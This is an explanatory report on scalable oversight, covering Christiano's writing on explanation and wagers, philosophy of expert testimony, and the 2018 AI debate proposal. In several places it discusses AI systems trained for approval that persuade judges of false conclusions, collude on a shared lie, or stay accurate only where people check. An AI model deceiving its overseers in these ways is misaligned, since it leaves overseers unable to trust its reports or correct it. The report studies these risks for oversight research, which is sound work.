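# Can AI Systems Justify Their Conclusions? Explanation, Persuasion and the Limits of What a Judge Can Check

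## The question and the terms needed to ask it

People use AI systems to reach conclusions they could not have reached alone, such as a diagnosis, a mathematical proof, a large piece of software, or the design of a machine. Before acting on such a conclusion, a person often has little to go on except the support the system offers for it. Since about the mid-2010s, researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, have asked whether that support can be enough. A system may be right but unable to give the person a good reason to believe it. It may also argue convincingly for something false, and the person may be unable to tell which is happening.

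In 2018 Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody in charge can follow. They can approve the design and wait to see how it turns out, but then they have checked nothing beforehand and would also have approved a bad design whose argument was equally hard to follow. Or they can refuse whatever they do not understand, which in Christiano's view would permanently rule out a large range of things that AI could do for them. The loss would probably include some of the most valuable proposals, since people have some chance of finding a design themselves if they can easily follow it. Refusal would also be hard to sustain, because an organisation that waits until it understands may lose ground to one that doesn't, and Christiano expected competition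 to push developers towards whatever AI was most effective.

Some hard tasks escape this dilemma because the result is easy to test. In *Adversarial collaboration*, on the website Arbital, Christiano imagines an employer whose staff are much smarter than she is. If she wants a good layout for the components on a chip, she can collect proposals, test each one and pay by result, even though she could not have drawn the layout herself. If she wants the same staff to design an AI that is smarter than everyone involved and will act on its own in the world, she has no clear way to measure how well they have done. The accelerator falls between these cases because it can be tested, but only after the money has been spent. The problem can also arise before an AI surpasses people at everything. Christiano pointed out that AI abilities are very uneven, so a system can be far ahead of people in one domain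 and behind them in many others.

### Approval after an explanation

Christiano had already asked the general question in *Human arguments and AI control*, a blog post on Arbital. The post is undated, but Arbital's copy of the index page for *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists it, and he last edited that page on 2 February 2016, so he probably wrote the post by early 2016. That would be at least two years before *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

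The post begins with two definitions of a good action. Under the first, an action is good to the extent that a person would approve of it after hearing its merits, drawbacks and alternatives explained in detail. The second instead uses the approval the person would give after long, idealised reflection, which roughly means thinking for as long as the matter needed, with the relevant facts and no mistakes in reasoning.

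Christiano considers the definition by reflection useful as a concept, and the definition by explanation "a lot more actionable". Nobody can carry out idealised reflection, so nobody can check what they would conclude from it about the accelerator. But a person can hear an explanation and answer yes or no, and developers can train an AI system on that answer.

In this kind of training, people score or compare a model's outputs, and an algorithm then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make outputs like the better-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model comes to produce outputs that its judges tend to approve of. A second model that has learned to predict the human scores often stands in for the people. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The Dwarkesh Podcast introduced Christiano as the researcher who led its invention at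 OpenAI.

Under the practical definition, a disastrous accelerator counts as good if the system can talk a person into approving it. So the definition is safe to use only where people can reliably tell good actions from bad ones by the explanations alone. The post *Advisor games* uses the same condition to explain what it means to understand a decision: someone who understands why a decision is good can tell it from a bad one by looking at the explanations, without trying both out.

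Christiano makes the condition harder to meet by assuming that the system picks its explanations to be "maximally compelling", not that it is honest or trying to help. This pessimism follows from how the training works. Developers shape the system through the reward, which depends on the judge's reaction, and a judge who doesn't know the right answer can reward only what looks like honesty. If the developers somehow knew that a system was honest, the judge could take its word about the accelerator and would hardly need the physics, so the difficult case is the one where the judge has to rely on the explanation itself.

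What would such an explanation have to contain? Christiano makes two demands:

- It must be able to introduce concepts that the person has never met and reasoning that is complex for them, and these will need explaining in their turn. An argument about the accelerator may rest on a piece of field theory, which rests on mathematics the listener lacks, and so on down.
- It must cover the alternatives to the recommended option as well as the option, and the evidence against the conclusion as well as the evidence for it. A list of the design's true advantages could be accurate in every line and still leave out the rival design that costs half as much.

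The second demand is in tension with the assumption about compelling explanations, because a system that optimizes for approval has little incentive to volunteer evidence against itself. Christiano eases this tension by having processes with different goals produce different parts of the explanation, so that one process is rewarded for producing counterevidence. He says the result may look more like argument than explanation. *Advisor games* also allows the explanation to be a back-and-forth with the user, or a contest in which additional AI systems help to find flaws.

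Christiano then asks whether any of this is feasible even in principle, or whether there is "an inherent gap" between what a system can conclude and what it can convincingly justify to someone else. He does not answer the question in the post.

### Completeness and soundness

In this report, the *judge* is the person or weaker AI model that must decide whether to rely on an AI system's conclusion. The judge has less knowledge or less time than the system. A *conclusion* is anything the system presents as true or as the right thing to do. An *explanation* is everything the system tells the judge in support of the conclusion, including alternatives and counterevidence. An explanation is *compelling* if the judge accepts the conclusion after hearing it, even if the conclusion is false. It is a *justification* if it gives the judge good reason to accept the conclusion.

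A justification need not describe how the system reached its conclusion. A system might conclude that 8,051 is not a prime number by trying divisors one after another, by using a sophisticated algorithm or by something closer to a hunch. In each case, the line 83 × 97 = 8,051 justifies the claim to anyone who can multiply. For this conclusion and this judge, there is no *gap* between what the system can conclude and what it can justify. The worry about the accelerator is that it may have no such short check.

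Explanation can fail by lacking either of two properties, whose names come from logic and computer science. *Completeness* means that the system can make the true conclusions it reaches compelling to the judge. *Soundness* means that it cannot make false conclusions compelling.

Both failures can happen at a garage. Completeness fails when a good mechanic hears a faint hum, knows that a wheel bearing is about to go, and tells the customer, but can't say anything that he can distinguish from sales talk. He drives off, and the bearing fails a week later. Soundness fails when a less scrupulous mechanic shows the same customer a dirty but serviceable air filter, explains what dirt does to an engine, and sells him a repair he doesn't need.

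Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A customer can avoid every needless repair by refusing all repairs, or get every necessary one by agreeing to all of them. The people who turn down any accelerator they can't understand have chosen soundness over completeness. A useful procedure needs a good measure of both.

A little notation shows how the two pull against each other. For a conclusion *c*, let *E* be the set of explanations that the system can produce and that the rules of the procedure allow. Let *a*(*c*) be the chance that the judge accepts *c* after hearing the most compelling of them:

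*a*(*c*) = max over *e* in *E* of Pr(the judge accepts *c* after hearing *e*)

Completeness requires *a*(*c*) to be close to 1 for every true conclusion the system can reach, and soundness requires it to be close to 0 for every false one. The system's ability to explain affects *a*(*c*) through the set *E*, and the judge's ability to evaluate explanations affects it through the probability.

If the system becomes a better explainer and the judge doesn't change, *E* grows. Enlarging *E* can't lower the maximum over it, so *a*(*c*) rises or stays the same for both true and false conclusions. Better explaining can therefore repair a lack of completeness, but it can't repair a lack of soundness and may well make it worse. For soundness to improve, either the judge must respond differently to what he hears or the rules must remove misleading explanations from *E*, for instance by having someone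 else supply the counterevidence. This is much of why Christiano's second demand matters so much.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

The question "Is there a gap between reaching a conclusion and justifying it?" can mean at least four things, and evidence about one may be of very little use in answering the others.

The question can be whether, in principle, there is some truth within a system's reach that no explanation, under any procedure, would let a less able judge tell from a falsehood. The judge can then be assumed to be patient, consistent and free of bias. Christiano has said about debate that human bias worries him less than the more basic possibility that even an unbiased judge would not be led to the truth. Mathematics and argument are the natural tools for this question. Experiments can make an answer more or less plausible, but no finite number of failed explanations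 proves that a good one does not exist.

The question can also be about a particular judge with limited time. Suppose the accelerator design has a justification in ten thousand steps, each of which the official who has to sign can understand. There is no gap in principle, but there is a very large one if she has only until Friday. Christiano's post also considers this practical case. It describes a user who has little time to think, in a domain full of unfamiliar abstractions, and who wants to decide nearly as well as the experts would if they cared about her interests. On this reading the size of the gap depends on the judge, so a physicist from a neighbouring field may be able to check a design that a minister has to take on trust.

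A third reading concerns the systems that exist now. Knowing something doesn't guarantee the skill to explain it, and the Arbital post describes two ways of lacking that skill. A brilliant expert has trouble explaining her reasoning to a layperson because the gap between them is so great, while a four-year-old has trouble explaining his to anyone because he can't yet communicate well or keep track of what the listener has in mind. Christiano thought the AI of the time was hard to use for studying the question, partly because it had too much of the child's problem, and he proposed human experts and lay judges as a stand-in. He said he wanted to study only the human's ability to evaluate explanations, and that building systems able to explain themselves was a separate research problem.

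Language models have since made direct experiments possible, but the two abilities are still easy to confuse. When a judge fails to reach the truth with a model's help, the model may have explained badly, the judge may have lacked practice, or the matter may have been impossible to explain to that judge. Only the third would be a lasting obstacle. If the model explained badly, a better model could reverse the result.

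The last question is what happens once developers reward a system for persuading judges. Judges may do well with explanations from a model that nobody has trained to persuade them, but this is limited evidence of how they would do after such training, because the training changes which explanations they hear. Suppose a judge would see through 99 of every 100 explanations that a system might offer for some false conclusion. If the system offers one at random, he has a 1 per cent chance of being fooled. If training lets the system try 500 explanations, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of fooling him, the chance that it finds at least one that does is above 99 per cent, even though the judge is as careful as before. Training then rewards the system for repeating that explanation.

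## How laypeople judge experts, and the first proposed mechanism

Christiano's Arbital post describes how people could stand in for AI in experiments on explanation. A group of experts advises a user who barely understands their field. They might be finance professionals advising a consumer on financial products, or physicists helping an undergraduate predict the result of a new high-energy experiment. The experts don't care about the user or about what is true. The user has little time and can influence them only by choosing what to reward them for. Christiano limits her to rewards because developers have the same kind of control over an AI system through its training. She could, for instance, ask one expert for a recommendation, ask another to argue against it, and reward whichever she finds more persuasive.

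A trial would need only a few experts, a judge who doesn't know their field and a hard question. Christiano suggested starting with sessions of two to eight hours. The experimenters would then compare the judge's answer with the answer the experts would have given, or with the truth if it is known. He wanted the same experts to face many judges and to work together afterwards on their tactics, so that they would be more likely to find any that worked.

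A method that works with human experts might still fail with AI. The Arbital post warns that an AI may be much further ahead of its users than a physicist is ahead of an undergraduate, and will probably think in much less familiar ways. Human experts may also stay civil even when breaking the norms of conversation would help them win, or may be bad at deception. Christiano worried more about alien thinking than about the size of the gap. Experts with plenty of time are already far more capable than laypeople with little, and he expected human work on AI control to have stopped mattering by the time AI had a lead that large. That may be a good reason to study the smaller gap first, but it isn't evidence that a method that works there would work on a larger one. A failure would be easier to interpret, because a procedure that can't get the truth out of polite physicists who explain themselves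 well will probably do no better with a system that is further ahead and more deceptive.

### Deferring to one expert and choosing between two

The philosophical literature on this question goes back to Plato, though Christiano wrote that he didn't really know of any literature on it. In the *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a layperson can rationally believe something without having any evidence for it, as long as she has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it. He thought this was true even if she hasn't done the research, could never learn to do it, and can't assess or understand the expert's evidence. He used his own belief in relativity as an example. He had struggled with first-year calculus and suspected that no amount of work would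 let him follow the evidence, but he thought it rational to believe the theory anyway.

His main argument is that it would be absurd to require people to have their own evidence for every rational belief. In a complex society, people collectively know far more than any one of them could check, so under that requirement their beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more. Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, from a series of experiments that cost perhaps $10 million. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps 50 more, and the group that analysed about a third of the data spent another 60 person-years on it. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

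Hardwig concluded that a rational layperson usually defers. She may raise objections, but she has to let the expert judge them, and she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) reports that Grundmann went further in 2021, arguing that once we learn what an authority believes, we should stop using our own reasoning on the question as evidence either way. The paper objects that this picture of experts and laypeople fits too easily with the idea of a natural hierarchy of intelligence. Grundmann's view would also leave a judge with no use for explanations, since she can't evaluate one without reasoning about the question.

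Deference does little to help Christiano's user. Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse it when she has reason to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues, and Christiano's experts don't care about the truth. The user may know that the physicist has done the research and still have no reason to believe him. Hardwig also grants that when the best experts disagree, a layperson has no method for choosing between them and must suspend judgement or decide on some nonrational basis.

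Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was less pessimistic about this last case. He asked whether a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over a rival without becoming an expert herself. Much of what the experts say will be *esoteric*, meaning the novice can't tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. *Exoteric* statements are ones she can check.

An argument can help a novice in two ways. She gets *direct* justification if she gains good reason to believe the premises and that they support the conclusion, as with the line 83 × 97 = 8,051. She gets *indirect* justification if the way the experts argue shows her who knows more. Suppose one expert replies to every point and the other replies to none. The novice can't tell whether the replies are correct, but greater knowledge would explain the pattern, and the expert who knows more is more likely to be right. Goldman calls this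 evidence inconclusive and warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. This warning applies with more force to AI systems trained to persuade.

Goldman considers four sources of evidence the novice can use besides the arguments: agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records.

Agreement is often worth less than it seems. Let *H* be the disputed claim, and suppose that expert *X* would believe *H* with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Learning that *X* believes *H* multiplies the odds on *H* by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If a second expert *Y* agrees, this multiplies the odds again, by

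Pr(*Y* believes *H*, given that *X* does and *H* is true) / Pr(*Y* believes *H*, given that *X* does and *H* is false)

If *Y* has done independent research and is as reliable as *X*, this ratio is also 4, and a novice who began at even odds goes from 80 to 94 per cent confidence. If *Y* believes whatever *X* believes, both probabilities are 1 and the novice stays at 80 per cent, however many such followers *X* has. Goldman shows that *Y*'s agreement also adds no evidence if *Y* follows *X* only some of the time but is no more likely to do so when *X* is right. Likewise, if a thousand copies of one AI model all make the same mistakes, their agreement would add nothing to the first copy's answer.

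Ratings and credentials share this problem, since the people who award them largely confirm that a candidate agrees with them about methods and basic facts. An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. But this evidence helps only if one expert is less compromised than the other, and it doesn't reveal a bias that a whole field shares.

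Goldman puts the most hope in track records. Most people today can't judge a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can see that she has some way of knowing. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right drug from tens of thousands. Goldman admits that novices can seldom consult such records, and a juror can't look up the witnesses. A further difficulty in the accelerator case is that the record would cover only designs that people had already tested. A system trained for approval might be accurate wherever people were going to check and unreliable everywhere else.

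Using these sources well also takes some knowledge of the field. To tell whether two oncologists formed their opinions independently, a patient might have to know who trained them and which trials they both relied on. Goldman described his findings as "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

### Knowledge that the expert can't put into words

Hardwig's layperson can't follow the expert's reasons. According to an older argument, the expert may be unable to state them. Michael Polanyi set out the case in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face at a glance, but almost any description they could give would fit millions of other faces. Medical students can read about the symptoms of a disease, but they have to learn to recognise it at the bedside, under a teacher's guidance.

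Polanyi explained this by how attention works. A person relies on many small cues while attending to the whole they form, and the cues stop working if he attends to them instead, just as a batsman who looks at his bat will miss the ball. Analysis can identify some of the cues, and Polanyi thought it could deepen understanding if the person then put the parts back together. But he denied that instruction could ever be complete, because the pupil always has to discover something the teacher could not tell him.

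A standard example is sorting day-old chicks by sex. According to Thornton (2020), in *tacit knowledge*, a newly qualified sorter can do 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95 per cent accuracy, after four to six weeks of instruction and practice. Some accounts imply that even the sorters can't explain how they do it. Thornton thinks this may distort the facts, since many sorters learned with diagrams that they later stopped needing. He also rejects Polanyi's general argument that recognition always depends on cues the person isn't attending to. A man may recognise his raincoat by the look of the sleeve and shoulder and be fully aware of that look, although he can describe it only as "like this".

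Polanyi's examples show that people can't always describe how they reached a conclusion, but a justification doesn't have to include that description. A poultry farmer doesn't need a chick sorter's reasons, because he can check the sorting by raising some of the chicks and seeing which become hens. Tacit knowledge remains an obstacle only when the judge has no such check and must rely on the expert's reasons.

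### Betting on what the judge will conclude

In his 2014 post *Of arguments and wagers*, Christiano had already proposed a mechanism for helping someone in the layperson's position. His aim was to eventually delegate decisions to very intelligent machines. In the post, Alice and Bob disagree about whether raising the minimum wage is a cost-effective way to fight poverty. Both want to convince Judy, who has much less time and knowledge than they do.

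Suppose at first that Judy could evaluate the arguments if she thought about them for long enough. She asks Alice and Bob to bet $100 against each other on what she will conclude. If one of them refuses, she can treat the case as settled without hearing the arguments. If both accept, she hears the arguments, and her conclusion decides who wins the bet.

Judy can learn more from the odds Alice and Bob will accept. Suppose each is willing to stake 2 to win 1. A bettor with a 2/3 chance of winning breaks even at these odds, because they win 1 twice as often as they lose 2. So Alice and Bob presumably each think their own chance is at least 2/3, and they can't both be right. Judy takes the other side of both bets.

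| Judy decides for | Bet with Alice | Bet with Bob | Judy's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | pays 1 | collects 2 | gains 1 |
| Bob | collects 2 | pays 1 | gains 1 |

She gains 1 whatever she decides, so she has no financial reason to favour either side. If hearing the case would take an hour and she values an hour at $60, she can have each side stake $120 to win $60, and the $60 she is certain to gain covers her time.

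At very small stakes, Alice and Bob will both accept poor odds just for the chance to persuade Judy, so she keeps raising the stakes. Eventually they may be willing to bet only at nearly the same odds, which Judy can then use as her probability without hearing the case. If their odds stay apart, her guaranteed profit becomes large enough to pay for her time.

So far the bets have saved Judy some time, but they don't help if the case is too complex for her. Christiano therefore applies the same procedure to parts of the case. Alice might offer a short summary of what a study shows. If Bob thinks it's misleading, he offers his own, and they bet on which one Judy would find more helpful in the context of the original argument. Either summary may depend on further claims, which they can dispute in the same way. Judy must interpret each claim as she would have at the start. If Bob has called an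 algorithm "efficient", he can't win by explaining later that the word has a technical meaning, unless she would have understood it that way from the beginning.

For long arguments Christiano replaces dollars with *attention points*, each worth perhaps a minute of Judy's time. The initial supply equals the time she is willing to spend on the whole issue, and anyone who runs out can make no further claims. He suggests staking at most 1/√*N* of the total supply on each of *N* similar claims. *N* independent even bets of size *s* typically leave a bettor about *s*√*N* up or down, so with larger stakes luck alone could exhaust the supply. If Judy sets aside 600 minutes for an argument with 100 claims, each claim can carry a stake of up to 60 minutes. The stakes could then total 6,000 minutes, ten times what she has set aside. This can work because she hears only a few of the disputes, and the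 prospect of a hearing discourages bad claims in the rest.

Alice and Bob also have a reason to settle disputes without Judy. If each expects a 60 per cent chance of winning, her profit comes at their expense, and both may do better by looking for more evidence or consulting another expert.

Christiano illustrates this with an argument about how many trees there are in North America. Alice and Bob are experts who both know the facts, and Judy knows nothing about the subject. If Alice exaggerates the total, Bob can ask her for separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico. These have to add up to her total, so at least one of them must be too high. If it is the American figure, he can ask about the land east and west of the Mississippi, and so on down to a single hill, where the dispute is easy to resolve. The three countries cover about 22 million square kilometres, so if every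 step halved the area in dispute, Alice and Bob would be down to one square kilometre after about 25 steps. Alice can foresee this, so she shouldn't be willing to bet much on the lie, and Judy may never have to examine a hill.

Honest experts with different information would have a messier argument. Christiano expected them to combine several estimation methods instead of dividing up the map, and neither could be certain of winning.

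### What the wagers take for granted

The tree dispute suits the scheme unusually well because a false total must include a false count for some part, and anyone can count the trees on a hill. Many disputes lack one or both of these properties. An argument about the accelerator might divide into claims about field theory that Judy understands no better than the original claim. A doctor's diagnosis may rest on an overall impression that nobody can divide into parts, and such expert intuitions caused problems in the human experiments of 2020.

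Alice and Bob are betting on Judy's verdict, not on the facts. If Bob is wrong but Alice knows he would convince Judy, Alice will refuse the bet and Judy will treat the case as settled in Bob's favour. The bets can make an unreliable judge faster, but only the division into smaller claims could make her more reliable, and only if she judges those claims correctly.

When Christiano reposted the essay in 2020, one reader, cousin_it, objected that the odds would depend on whether Alice or Bob was richer and so more willing to take risks. Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of them will risk as much as Judy's time is worth. If neither will, Judy can risk her own attention by giving them minutes to bet with. Giving both the same number of minutes would also remove much of the advantage of wealth.

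Another reader, lionhearted, doubted that people would bet as confidently as they believe. Even if he were 99 per cent sure, he wouldn't stake 80 to win 1, because another person's willingness to bet against him would suggest he was wrong. He thought the problem would shrink if people made many quick bets from a large enough fund. Otherwise, Judy would get odds that understate how sure the experts were before someone offered to bet against them.

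The objection hardest to answer also came from cousin_it. On questions with more than two possible answers, Alice and Bob could cooperate to mislead Judy, which would be especially worrying if they were AIs. Judy would then need a way to check a dishonest expert's work, and choosing between two experts would not be enough. Christiano answered that the scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth, and that in general it relies on enough experts wanting to do so because it is the truth. That is a strong assumption, since the experts in his Arbital post don't care about the truth. An indifferent Bob would still expose Alice's lie about the trees if he gained points by it. But if both could gain more by telling the same lie, the betting rules would give neither a reason to challenge it.

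## Debate before a weaker judge: the 2018 proposal

Christiano's bets worked for the trees of North America because Bob could turn a dispute about a continent into a dispute about one hill. *AI safety via debate*, by Irving and colleagues, proposed a game for AI systems that narrows disputes in a similar way. The paper also connected the game to a branch of mathematics that studies what a weak checker can learn from a powerful party she doesn't trust. That connection provided the strongest early argument against an inherent gap, because under ideal conditions a debate would let the judge check conclusions far beyond what she could work out herself.

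### Finding an answer and checking one

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses the example of a mathematical proof 1,000 binary symbols long, which a computer can check quickly. To find the proof by trying every possible string, the computer might have to test up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, a number with 302 digits, and the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before it finished.

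Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For a problem of size *n*, that could mean *n*² or *n*³ steps, but not 2ⁿ. They call this kind of growth *polynomial*, and they use it to sort problems into classes:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, such as multiplying two numbers.
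- NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in a polynomial number of steps, even if they are very hard to find. A large Sudoku is an example.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can reuse its memory, so it can work through an exponential number of possibilities one at a time. Finding the best move in Go is in this class if the game has a suitable limit on its length.

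Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Nearly all experts believe that PSPACE is much larger than the other two, but nobody has even proved that it is larger than P.

A judge who reads one system's answer and its supporting argument is like someone checking a completed Sudoku. Reading one argument is enough if the answer has a short check. A good move in Go has no obvious short check, because it has to be good against every reply the opponent could make, and the player's next move has to be good against every reply too.

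### Verifying by asking questions

A checker can sometimes verify more by asking questions than by reading. In Aaronson's example, King Arthur doesn't trust Merlin, an all-powerful wizard. They have two networks, each of about 10,000 points joined by lines. Merlin claims that no relabelling of the points would turn one network into the other. A list of all the relabellings would not fit in the observable universe. There is evidence that a short written proof always exists, but nobody has shown that it does.

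Arthur can instead pick one of the networks at random, shuffle its labels in private and ask Merlin which one it was. If the networks really are different, Merlin can always tell. If they are the same, he can only guess, because the shuffled copy could have come from either. His chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

The procedure is complete, and Arthur can bring it as close to sound as he likes by repeating it. He learns nothing about why the networks differ, so a justification can be very strong without giving the judge any understanding. The procedure depends on Merlin being unable to see which network Arthur picked.

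*The Revitalized Relationship Between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP, and PSpace* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) recounts a 1990 proof that exchanges between a powerful party and a weak questioner can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. But the questioner has to know what to ask. Arthur's question was ingenious, and a minister who has to approve an accelerator may not think of its equivalent.

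A second powerful party could look for the weak points on her behalf. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagine a voter who is too busy to hear more than a tiny part of a debate between two candidates. They proved that every PSPACE problem has a debate format in which she can pick the right winner with high probability by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the debate is. They first presented this result in 1993, about 25 years before OpenAI took up the idea. OpenAI added the plan to train AI systems this way, with people as the judges.

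### The debate game

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in May 2018. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides who won. Her instructions might be "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Training rewards each system for winning. After training, a user can ask for an answer and skip the debate.

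In a debate, one system's gain is always the other's loss. This addresses part of the objection to Christiano's bets, which was that Alice and Bob might both profit from telling Judy the same lie. If Bob can win the debate by exposing Alice's lie, he has a reason to do it. Neither system has to lie, since both are allowed to give the same answer.

In the paper's example, a judge asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might have changed her mind after each of these statements, so the debate should continue, even if she feels sure, until one side no longer expects to change her mind and gives up.

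A full case for Bali would have to answer every objection, every reply to those answers, and so on through an enormous tree of arguments. The debate follows only one path through that tree. This can be enough because each side looks for the path that is worst for its opponent, so if Alice's best objection to Bali fails, her weaker ones would presumably have failed too. Similarly, an amateur can get a good idea of which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play one game and counting the score.

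All of this rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. To get a result they could prove, they replaced the human judge with an efficient procedure *H*, which reads the question *q* and the statements *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and outputs 1 if Alice wins. If Alice speaks first, she can force a win exactly when

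there is an *x*₀ such that, for every *x*₁, there is an *x*₂ such that … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

If neither debater makes a statement, the judge can settle only problems in P. One statement from Alice lets her settle problems in NP, because Alice can supply the solution for her to check. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. The proof takes two lines, because a textbook theorem already describes PSPACE by formulas whose alternating quantifiers correspond to the debaters' turns.

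In this idealised setting, debate is both complete and sound for PSPACE problems, even when the full reasoning is exponentially long, because the side with the true answer can reply to anything the other side says. But the theorem allows a different judging procedure *H* for each problem, chosen to make the debate work. It doesn't show that an actual person, judging in her usual way, would follow the right one.

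### Ten rounds for 1,024 numbers

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the sum of a list of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look at only one number on the list. The true total is 51,200, but Alice says it is 52,000.

Bob asks Alice for the sum of each half of the list. Her two figures have to add up to 52,000, so at least one of them must be wrong. The true sums are 25,500 and 25,700, and Alice says 25,500 and 26,500. Bob disputes the second figure, and Alice has to split those 512 numbers into two groups of 256. After ten rounds, one number is left. Alice has to say it is 850, and the judge looks at the list and sees that it is 50.

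The judge has done ten easy additions and looked up one number. She still doesn't know what the other 1,023 numbers add up to. If Alice had told the truth, she could have given the correct figures whichever half Bob disputed, and the last number would have matched the list.

Doubling the length of the list adds only one round, so a billion numbers would take about 30. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. The debaters would need about 100 rounds to settle how many primes are below 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰), and the judge would finish by checking whether a single number is prime.

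### The experiment with handwritten digits

The 2018 paper reports one small experiment, which had no human participants. It used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that received only a few pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, the network identified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time from six pixels and 48.2 per cent from four.

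In each debate, two programs could see the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they couldn't falsify, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. An image counted as a success only if the true digit won against each of the nine false digits.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar names its digit first | Debate, liar can change its story |
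|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The judge did much better with debate, and much of the gain depended on making the liar commit to one digit in advance. The sum example also relies on commitment, since Alice would avoid being caught if she could change her total halfway through. Some of the improvement may come simply because half of the pixels were chosen by a program that had the correct digit and the goal of getting the judge to pick it.

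The experiment provides very little evidence about people. The debaters found their moves by search, with full access to the judge, and could not use language to mislead it. A pixel is also much harder to misinterpret than a sentence about physics. The paper also describes a similar, informal game with human debaters and a human judge, who had to decide whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. It reports that lying was extremely difficult, but leaves formal trials to later work. Other researchers have since run debates with human judges.

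### What the theorem assumes

The theorem gives Alice and Bob unlimited computing power, so in the sum example Bob always knows which half is wrong. If he had to guess, Alice could put the whole error in one half every time, and his chance of following it through ten rounds would be 1 in 1,024. The rest of the time he would end up disputing a correct number and lose. A version of this problem arose in the 2020 experiments, where the honest debater couldn't find the flaw in some false arguments.

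The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake, and its guarantee can fail for a judge who is right nearly all the time. Suppose she would misread just one of the 1,024 numbers, taking a 50 for an 850. If Alice knows which one, she can put her whole error there, and Bob's correct challenges will lead the judge to that number. The judge can then reach the wrong verdict every time, even though she reads the other 1,023 numbers correctly.

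People also make systematic mistakes. Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They suggested using several judges, training them, or avoiding the kinds of question that people judge badly. They also worried about mathematics that the judge does not know. If Alice and Bob have narrowed a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long to one inference, the judge may be able to see that the inference is valid without knowing what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and left the question of whether people can do it reliably to future experiments.

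The question also has to break into parts, as the count of trees did, so that a false answer produces at least one false part. A simulation has this property if each step follows strictly from the one before, because Alice and Bob can keep halving the stretch of time in dispute until they disagree about a single step. If the steps involve chance, Alice can describe a run of luck in which every step is plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely, and Bob has no false step to point to. "AI Safety via Debate" leaves this problem open. It also leaves open whether debate works for questions that require weighing different kinds of evidence together, unless the evidence combines by something as simple as addition.

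Even if all these assumptions held, the theorem is about perfect play, which training only approximates. Both systems might learn to be honest and then get worse at exposing lies, because there are none left to expose. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

### Questions on which the truth can lose

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, asked what happens when a debate is too short. In their simplest model, the world is a long list of facts, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Each debater can reveal one fact per round and can't lie about it. The judge updates her beliefs correctly on each fact but ignores the possibility that the debaters are choosing facts to suit themselves. If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater can reveal, the truth wins, because the honest side can reveal them all. If it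 depends on even one more, the judge can end up as wrong as possible.

Some questions are *unfair* because one side has a much longer case to make. Suppose a machine works only if all 20 of its parts work, and the judge starts by giving each part an even chance. All 20 do work, but the debate has only nine rounds. The honest debater shows that nine parts work, while the other debater says nothing relevant. Because 11 parts remain unchecked, the judge gives the machine only 1 chance in 2,048 of working, even though all the evidence presented was favorable.

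Other debates are *unstable*. Suppose a light is on if an odd number of its 20 switches are up. The judge thinks each switch has a one in a thousand chance of being up, but all of them are. She begins 98 per cent sure that the light is off. When a debater reveals that one switch is up, she becomes 98 per cent sure that the light is on. Each further switch revealed changes her mind again, so whoever speaks last wins.

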